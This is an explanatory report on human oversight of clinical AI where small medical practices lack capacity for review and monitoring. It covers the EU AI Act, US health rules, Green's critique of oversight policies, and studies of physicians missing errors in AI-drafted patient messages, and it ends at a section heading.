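# Human oversight of AI where deployers lack the capacity to oversee

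## What human oversight means and what it takes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of American adults accepted AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Overseers need time, training and access, which a legal duty to oversee a system does not provide.

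Suppose a medical practice with three doctors keeps its patients' files in an electronic health record (EHR), the software through which much clinical AI reaches doctors. A vendor update adds two features. One automatically drafts replies to patients' questions. The other shows, beside each name on the day's schedule, the estimated risk that the patient will be hospitalized within the year. Nobody at the practice asked for either feature or has tested them.

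The practice is hypothetical, but each piece of the story has a real counterpart. Clinicians at WashU, the university in St. Louis, and its partner health system use a tool from the EHR company Epic that drafts replies to patients' messages using the relevant parts of the record. Elation Health's *Elation's AI-powered EHR is now powered by Claude* advertises an EHR for independent practices with AI that drafts letters and referrals from the chart. *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (2026), from the EHR company athenahealth, tells customers that every practice on its network of more than 170,000 clinicians receives every update automatically and cannot choose between versions. The AI features in that release were more modest than drafted replies or risk scores. They included, for example, an estimate of the patient's copay and a filter that moves junk faxes out of the staff's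 queue. The company also sends notices and training material in advance, so a practice that reads them would have some warning.

Presumably the doctor checks the drafts between appointments, before pressing "send". It is less clear who would notice if the risk scores were wrong for this practice's patients, who may be older, poorer or more rural than the people whose records went into the model. A doctor who sees a low score for a visibly frail patient can ignore it. But to find out that the scores run low for frail patients in general, someone would have to save the scores and later compare them with patients' outcomes, and in a practice of three doctors that is probably nobody's job.

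The practice in this story is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system in its own work. The EHR company is the developer, which builds or sells the system. EU law calls the developer the "provider", a word that in American health care means a clinician or clinic. More than one firm can be involved on the developer's side. For example, Elation's AI runs on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

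### In the loop, on the loop, and behind both

Discussions of oversight usually place a person "in" or "on" the loop, but people use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. The same distinction separates two neighboring steps on an older scale of automation, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

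On this test, the drafted reply puts the doctor in the loop, because it doesn't go out until she sends it. The fax filter puts the staff on the loop at best, because a fax leaves the queue whether or not anyone looks, and a misfiled test result stays lost until somebody searches for it. The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. A doctor is in the loop for the decision to call a high-risk patient in for a visit. She is on the loop for the risk score, which the software computes and displays regardless of what she does, but only if she has some way to correct it.

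*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks being in the loop as the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as the volume of work rises. Baum and Laux hold that oversight proper belongs on the loop, because a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process. Someone who approves everything without judging it is in the loop but oversees nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their view. Both sides agree that an approval is worth only as much as the judgment behind it. An EHR can require a doctor to press a button before a message goes out, but whether she reads the message first depends on her and her schedule.

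Organizations also step back and review whether a system is working, which neither phrase describes very well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being "over the loop": people set objectives and review performance in aggregate, which scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux count periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop that changes the system's future behavior but not the decision already made. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they watch the system's behavior across many cases and recalibrate or redesign it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts.

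A simpler division into two jobs is enough for asking who can do the work. *Case review* is a person checking an individual AI output, before or after it takes effect. *System monitoring* is an organization measuring how a system performs over many cases, and correcting or stopping it. Case review covers the real-time layer and any later check of a single case. System monitoring covers the systemic layer and the parts of compliance that depend on measured performance. It includes local evaluation, testing a system's accuracy or bias on the deployer's own data.

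The two jobs catch different errors. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, informaticists, computer scientists and lawyers. One informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse notices the problem with one patient, then with another some months later, and a colleague had a similar case the year before. Each case looks like a one-off because neither of them sees enough such patients to recognize a pattern. Somebody would have to put the cases together, and reviewing each one more carefully would not help much.

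Monitoring, by contrast, can catch an error too late to prevent harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that anyone who reviews a sample of past decisions does so after they have taken effect. If a drafted reply tells a patient to keep taking the wrong dose, a quarterly audit comes too late for that patient. A deployer that does either monitoring or case review well therefore still needs the other, but a common shortcut is to rely on case review alone. A legal expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed compared relying on the physician in this way to a soccer coach ordering "everybody off the field except the goalie".

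Gaube and colleagues illustrate the full arrangement with a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews what the tool flags. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, clinical safety officers watch for declining accuracy, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. The framework allows one person to fill several of these roles, and in the three-doctor practice one person might have to fill them all. Baum and Laux see a real difficulty in that, because someone who runs a process finds it hard to keep a critical distance from it. Their first remedy is an independent overseer at another level of the organization, but a three-doctor practice has no other level. Their second is software that shows where the user's judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark,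 which a small practice would have to get from a developer.

### The five ingredients of review capacity

Both jobs draw on what can be called review capacity: time, skill, information, data and authority. The two jobs need them in different forms.

| Ingredient | Case review | System monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes per output, every working day | Hours set aside at intervals for as long as the system runs |
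| Skill | Knowledge of the field, such as medicine | Statistics, and an understanding of how models fail |
| Information | The patient's record, the grounds for the output, its known limits | The system's purpose, the developer's test results, notice of changes |
| Data | Little beyond the case at hand | Outputs and later outcomes for many cases, by patient group |
| Authority | Power to reject or change an output | Power to restrict, adjust or switch off the system |

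Oversight takes time, which AI is supposed to save. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, drafted replies cut clinicians' response time by about 20 seconds a message, but the mental effort of reviewing the drafts may offset the gain. A doctor who reads each draft closely loses some of the time saved, perhaps all of it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists conditions that include a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties while a person is overseeing, and a second independent reviewer for decisions with serious effects. A doctor who answers messages between patients does not meet the second condition. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and describes oversight at its most effective, so it should not be read as a minimum standard, but it does show how much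 staff thorough oversight would need.

Checking an AI system's individual outputs and monitoring its performance over time require skills that hardly overlap. A reviewer needs medical training to judge whether a reply about blood pressure medication is safe. Detecting drift, a decline in a risk model's accuracy caused by changes in patients or practices, takes someone who can choose a measure, set a threshold and tell a real decline from noise. Even large institutions struggle to find someone to do this monitoring. A computer scientist interviewed by Owens and colleagues could think of no existing role that was a natural fit, and suggested creating a new, well-paid one.

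Information and data are easy to confuse. Information is what a reviewer can learn about the output under review and the system that produced it, such as why the score is high, what the model leaves out, and how the developer tested it. Much of this comes from the developer, and a deployer has it only if the developer shares it. Data is the record of the system's outputs and what then happened to the patients. The practice holds part of that record, but three doctors may see too few patients of any one kind for a pattern to show.

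According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), a reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Formal authority can be hard to use in practice. The EDPS report describes an algorithm that Poland's job centers used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A doctor in a small practice is better placed, since she can usually disregard a score without asking anyone. But she may lack the authority needed for system monitoring. If the model is part of an EHR that updates itself, the power to adjust it or switch off a single feature may belong to the developer.

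Some researchers would add a sixth ingredient, "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer actually tries to reduce the risk. It is one of four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS report adopts from Sterz and colleagues, along with a means of intervening, access to relevant information, and the agency to override. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why intentions matter. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff who had the power to stop wrong notices passed them on, under targets that rewarded volume. The list above omits intentions because a rich deployer can lack them as easily as a poor one.

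### Two questions and a test case

The first question is whether oversight rules assume capacity that many deployers lack. Proposals for safeguards often mention this possibility in passing. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which recommends verification steps and diagnostic time-outs for doctors who use AI, acknowledges that some institutions will lack the staff, monitoring capacity or protected time to implement them. This is an expectation in a conceptual paper, which does not establish how many institutions lack each of these resources. If the shortage is real and common, the second question is how the rules should change. Lawmakers could require less of small deployers and more of developers, let some systems run without a reviewer, or help organizations share the people and data that none of them has alone.

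Small medical practices, those with ten or fewer clinicians, are a good place to study oversight where deployers lack the capacity for it. Mistakes there can injure people, so the case for oversight is strong. AI reaches these practices inside software they already use, often without a separate decision to adopt it. Developers supply the same models to very different institutions, so researchers can compare deployers while holding the technology roughly constant. The earlier move to electronic records also shows which American practices coped with new software and what help they had. A legal expert described the gap in oversight to Owens and colleagues, saying that people watch how well models work at a large academic health system but have "no idea how well they work in the southern Idaho community care center". All 21 interviewees did academic research in some capacity, so this is a view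 of small clinics from outside.

These practices are unusual in that the reviewer is a licensed professional. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, notes that accountability requirements in health care allow only qualified individuals to be responsible for care. A doctor therefore brings skill and authority to case review that the Polish advisers did not have, and that the manager of a small firm who screens job applicants with AI may not have either. If doctors in small practices cannot review AI outputs properly, less qualified reviewers with as little time will probably do no better, but evidence that doctors can would not show that the others can too. The license matters much less for system monitoring, because it certifies that a doctor can treat patients, not that she can track a model's error rate.

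## What oversight laws require and what they assume

The European Union has a general law that requires human oversight of AI. The United States has narrower rules, scattered across civil rights, medical device and insurance law. The rules differ in whom they bind and in whether they call for case review, system monitoring or both. Most of them assign an oversight task without addressing whether the organization responsible has the review capacity to do it.

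### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety legislation already covers, or if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Many medical devices are in the first group, and hiring systems are in the second. A tool that only drafts a doctor's messages may be in neither group, in which case the articles discussed here would not apply to it.

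Article 14 is about design, so it mainly binds the developer. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. As Bauer (2026) summarizes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Most of these abilities are for case review, though someone who monitors a system would also need to know its limits and be able to stop it.

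The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Three of the five ingredients of review capacity appear in or near that phrase: skill, authority, and, through training, some of the information. Time is missing unless "support" includes it. The article sets no staffing level or maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organize their own resources.

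Deployers must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the amount of work involved seems to depend on what the developer wrote. Instructions to compare error rates by age group every quarter would demand far more monitoring than instructions to watch for malfunctions. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the authorities and the developer or distributor, and suspend use, though a deployer that measures nothing will seldom have such a reason.

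The Act gives deployers mostly light duties for monitoring a system. The technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on data quality, documentation and accuracy, fall on developers. Article 26 contains no general duty to test a system's accuracy on the deployer's own cases. Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as they control it. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, and with an online EHR the developer may hold most of them. Six months would also be too short for the hypothetical practice's risk score, which predicts hospitalization within a year, but the article also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, which here would presumably be longer.

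A provision in the July 2026 amendment to the Act likewise permits local evaluation for bias without requiring it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the new text, which allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards and where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provision makes clear that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

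The Act's competence requirement for case review is only one line long, but meeting it could take a good part of an employee's week. A three-doctor practice could meet it fairly easily for a diagnostic tool, but a small firm that screens job applicants with AI would have to find or train somebody who understands both hiring and the system's limits.

Some of what the overseer needs is also outside the deployer's control. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's development and compliance teams to turn the developer's duties into a checklist. Their test case was a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The firm that builds such a system must show that it complies, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. They argue that the deployer,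 which depends on both companies, may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to widen these information gaps. An EHR company that builds on a model from Anthropic and the practices that buy from it are in a similar position to the recruitment system's developer and deployer.

Even a well-informed regulator would find it hard to tell whether a deployer's oversight is real. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, points out that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to override the system, while an inspector sees only that the deployer assigned and trained someone. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification similarly keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to oversee it cannot in fact overturn its output. An inspector could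 test this ability directly by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches, but neither article provides for such a test.

No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet, so any account of how well the oversight duties work is still a prediction. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

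The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies beyond high-risk systems. Deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help deployers, especially small and medium-sized firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples. This is one of the few places where the Act allows for the possibility that a deployer does not yet have the skills it needs.

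A further change could widen the imbalance between developers and deployers. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for high-risk products where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The articles it may limit include Article 14, which requires a design that people can oversee, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to oversee. Given the condition of equal protection, these products need not become harder to oversee, but deployers would have to look to product safety law for the controls they rely on.

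### American rules for clinical AI

The American rule closest to a monitoring duty comes from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper flowcharts. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule covers any health care provider or supplier receiving Medicare payments. Few practices that treat older adults would be exempt.

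The regulation has three parts. Covered organizations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each tool they identify, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two requirements in May 2025, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule.

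A score for the risk of hospitalization almost certainly uses the patient's age, so the hypothetical practice would have to find this out and then act to reduce the risk of discrimination. The letter suggests reading published research and asking the developer which inputs the tool uses. To reduce the risk, an organization might train its staff, let a qualified professional override the tool, or audit the tool's performance in real use. No particular step is compulsory. The letter also says that age often has a legitimate clinical purpose and may need less attention than race.

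One of the letter's examples shows how case review and monitoring can work together. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a fingertip to measure blood oxygen, can give readings that are too high in patients with darker skin. A clinic can train its staff to look for other signs of respiratory distress, which improves the review of each patient, and can audit whether they do so. A small practice could manage the training in an afternoon because researchers have already published the fault, but nobody will have published a study of how a new risk score performs on that practice's patients.

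The duty to identify risky tools also depends on a tool's inputs rather than its performance. A model that never receives a patient's race can still be less accurate for Black patients, perhaps because they had less access to care and so have less complete records. The general ban could cover the resulting discrimination, but the practice would have no duty to identify the model as risky unless it used another listed trait. The rule therefore does not require local evaluation, although an organization might well choose it to show reasonable efforts.

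When the Office for Civil Rights judges whether an organization made reasonable efforts to identify risk, it may consider the organization's size and resources. It would likely expect more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a smaller provider. This keeps small practices from being held to a standard they can't meet, but it doesn't give their patients anyone else to check the tools. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* advises that a practice's liability is separate from the developer's, so a practice can't avoid liability by blaming the company that sold the tool.

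The regulation is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule insofar as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but the official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions. Enforcement is less certain. The Office for Civil Rights sent its letter ten days before a change of administration, and the American College of Radiology warned ahead of the May 2025 deadline that shifting priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

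The same set of regulations contains a much plainer requirement for case review. Under 45 CFR 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, or when the original contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions would often qualify. The rule is easy to understand and inspect, and it specifies the skill required. But a small practice is unlikely to employ a translator, so using AI for this work still means paying for one. The rule is much harder to satisfy with a token check than a general call for "oversight", but it makes the tool less useful to the practices that can least afford human translation.

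The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. It must also display or analyze medical information and support the professional's decisions, and it must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. Software that meets these conditions can reach doctors without any FDA review of whether it works.

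The exemption places a design condition on the developer and assumes that the clinician has the skill and time to assess the software's reasoning. The developer does not have to show that clinicians do so. FDA guidance excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because a clinician would not have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. A doctor with thirty patients that day could also lack the time to do this for a routine decision, but the exclusion depends on the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's schedule.

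In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance and relaxed part of it. The older version favored software that offered a clinician several options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense when there is only one good option, but the clinician then sees no alternatives that might prompt a second thought, so more depends on whether he or she examines the basis for the recommendation.

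California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when deciding whether to approve care, but the software itself may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and revise its use to improve accuracy.

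The assumption of capacity is more reasonable here than in most of the other rules. Insurers handle large numbers of claims and employ clinicians and analysts, so they have the data and the people for monitoring. But they may lack a reason to give each reviewer enough time, because reviewing claims and approving care both cost money. The law specifies what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time for the review.

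| Rule | Who must act | Job | What the rule presupposes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer | Design that allows oversight | Overseers who can use the controls | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Case review; monitoring based on the developer's instructions | Competent staff with authority; useful instructions | Same dates |
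| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health organizations with federal funding | Finding and reducing discrimination risk | Knowledge of a tool's inputs; some means of checking its effects | In force, enforcement uncertain |
| 45 CFR 92.201 | Health organizations with federal funding | Case review of important machine translations | Access to a qualified translator | In force |
| FDA exemption | Developer | Design that allows case review | Clinicians with time and skill to examine the basis | In force, guidance revised January 2026 |
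| California SB 1120 | Health insurer | Case review of denials; periodic review of the tool | Qualified clinicians; outcome data | In force |

None of these provisions requires evidence, before a system goes into use, that the people assigned to review its outputs can catch its errors.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

The best-known critique of such laws, Green's (2022) *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, centers on that omission. Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about contested risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found them by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy, following up academic articles and news stories, and looking for material from the risk assessment tools' developers and managers.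 He sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasized.

Twenty of the documents in Green's survey restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the decision. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, to rule out rubber-stamping. These figures shouldn't be read as shares of the world's laws. For instance, all ten documents on the risk assessments are among the fourteen that stress discretion. The survey also predates the final AI Act, so it covers the 2021 proposal. It concerns government, though Green thinks much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

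Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask. A nominal human reviewer can easily satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Giving people discretion does not help if they override good advice and follow bad advice, which Green argues is the usual pattern in experiments and in the courts. The documents that ask for meaningful involvement never define it precisely, but he draws three elements from them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and avoid depending on it. The final Article 14 of the AI Act lists very similar abilities, so if he is right about the seven documents, the Act has the same problem. However, the evidence on how well reviewers perform is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

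Green's second objection is that requiring a human overseer makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt, then shifts blame to that person when it fails. This would hold even if reviewers did somewhat better. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds that the chief and the companies, who chose to deploy it, bore more of the responsibility.

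Green finds a related confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But Green argues that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it must be good enough to justify changing them. The FDA exemption has a milder form of this problem. Doctors buy decision support because they expect it to improve some of their decisions, and the law exempts it from review on the understanding that they will not primarily rely on it. The law does not contradict itself, since software can influence a decision without being its primary basis, but a busy doctor may still come to rely on it primarily.

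### What a required human still provides

Green does not propose letting algorithms run unsupervised, and even on his pessimistic reading of the evidence, there is a good reason to keep human review. It makes a named person answerable for the decision and gives that person the power to stop it. Patients can ask that person for an explanation, and a court or licensing board can demand one. A reviewer who misses most subtle errors may still catch absurd ones, such as a drafted reply that tells a patient to take ten times the usual dose. California's rule on denials would be useful for accountability alone, since it gives a refused patient a clinician whose judgment can be challenged.

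This reply is strongest when the reviewer has real power over the outcome and something to lose by neglecting it. A licensed doctor usually has both, while the Robodebt staff had the formal power but little incentive to use it. The reply also does not address the complaint that the wrong person is blamed. Holding someone answerable is useful to the public only if that person could have prevented the harm.

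Green describes agencies in which leaders choose a system and junior staff take the blame for it, an account that fits small practices less well. In a practice of three doctors, the person who reviews the output may also own the business, so there is hardly any hierarchy. Blame can still shift from the developer to the practice. If an EHR company adds a risk score in an automatic update, a rule that holds the doctor responsible for every decision she makes with it burdens someone who neither designed the score nor asked for it.

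### Institutional oversight and its price

Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which begins before a government agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited. For other uses, the agency would weigh how much individual discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous and open tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In all other cases, humans should decide by default, with an algorithm involved only where research shows that it helps.

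If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before use begins. His model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep collecting data on how staff use the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

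Green's procedure answers the first objection, because nobody may rely on human reviewers until someone has shown that they can do the job. It also makes leaders answer for the decision to adopt a system. But it requires far more of an organization than case review does. Green defines human oversight as judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is case review, and his replacement consists largely of evaluation, experiments and system monitoring. A doctor can review a drafted reply with the skills she already has, but to follow Green's procedure, her practice would need someone who can evaluate a model, design an experiment and analyze overrides by patient group. The practice's three doctors are also too few to serve as the experiment's subjects, and it has no body like a city council to approve the result.

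Green wrote his proposal for public agencies, and a private practice could not carry it out alone. Many agencies would struggle too, since a county welfare office may employ no more statisticians than a small clinic does. He would have developers run the early experiments, which they could do once for all their customers. But those experiments would not show how the tool and its reviewers perform in a particular clinic after its patients, staff or software change. If Green is right that case review is unreliable, small deployers must depend on the kind of oversight they are least equipped to provide.

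## Reviewing AI outputs one at a time

The reliability of case review depends on what the reviewer does in the short time between seeing an output and approving it. In the earlier example of the drafted reply, the draft appears on the doctor's screen next to the patient's message, often before she has thought about the question herself. She compares it with what she knows from sources such as the patient's chart and her training, then sends it unchanged, edits it, or writes her own reply instead.

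A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply can catch errors only by comparing it with the patient's chart, which is the one step the software can't enforce. Reading a short reply takes a few seconds. Opening the chart to confirm a dose takes longer, and a doctor with a full inbox can skip it without anyone noticing. Automation bias also makes errors harder to catch, because after reading a fluent and plausible answer, she may look for reasons to agree with it instead of working out her own. Omissions are common, and they are especially hard to notice because a draft that ignores an urgent symptom may contain no false sentence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors.

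### A simulation with four planted errors

Biro and colleagues simulated this task for a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in a Baltimore-Washington hospital system. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts and could edit the drafts before sending them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

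Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent it unedited. At least another fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error, so an edit does not prove that the reviewer found the error. In a survey afterward, 75 percent of the participants agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90 percent agreed that they were trustworthy.

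The simulation was small, and all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without them. Some probably would have. Omissions were no harder to catch than plain mistakes. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each, by Fox and colleagues' reading of the results. The result is still a problem for any rule that relies on case review, because these were qualified doctors doing a familiar task with the faulty text in front of them.

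### From catch rates to errors sent

A simple formula turns a catch rate into a number of errors:

Errors reaching patients = N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of outputs, e is the share with errors, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the three-doctor practice gets 300 drafts a week, or 20 per doctor per working day. If 5 percent are wrong and the doctors catch 30 percent of those, a little less than in the simulation, 15 drafts are wrong each week and about 10 of them go out to patients.

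The values are illustrative, and the real error rate is hard to determine. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an AI checker over 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system, and it flagged 307, or about 20 percent. But some flags concerned tone or clarity, and when a physician reviewed 100 of the drafts, the checker's error codes exactly matched the physician's in only half.

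In the formula, halving the error rate does as much good as raising the catch rate from 30 to 65 percent. A developer can halve the error rate for all its customers at once, while raising the catch rate that much requires every doctor to become more than twice as good at catching errors.

The number of errors sent should also be compared with the number doctors make when they write replies themselves. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee et al., 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, with and without drafts from GPT-4o. Colleagues rated the answers without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, against 7 of those that began as editable drafts. Patients can therefore be better off when doctors review good drafts imperfectly than when doctors have no drafts, at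 least for general questions that don't depend on a patient's chart.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Reviewers may become worse at catching errors as AI drafts improve. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, although as many as 4 in 18 were not.

In radiology and airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells when only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

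More reviewers did not necessarily help. At 10 percent prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than a single student did, because when each person is wrong more often than right, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely. A practice could avoid this by letting either of two doctors stop a draft. If each caught 30 percent of errors independently, together they would catch 51 percent. But their misses would overlap, because the rarity of errors makes both doctors more likely to miss them, and the practice would pay for two readings. It is uncertain how far results from students and cell images carry over to doctors and text.

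Some of the decline in checking is reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who keeps checking a draft only while the expected benefit exceeds the time spent. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. When the error rate is above that threshold, a worker who knows the true rate lets through the same number of errors per draft however good the AI is, because she checks less as the drafts improve.

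Problems start when the reviewer overestimates the AI. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of her own time per task but adds 33.5 minutes to the total time spent, once someone has dealt with the errors she missed. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewing model that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of documents, compared with none when given the real rate. Doctors could easily underestimate the error rate too, because they judge it by the errors they notice.

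Lower vigilance can't cancel out a large improvement in the drafts, though. If the error rate in the practice fell from 5 to 3 percent, nine drafts a week would be wrong. Even if the doctors caught none of them, fewer errors would reach patients than before.

### When checking takes longer than writing

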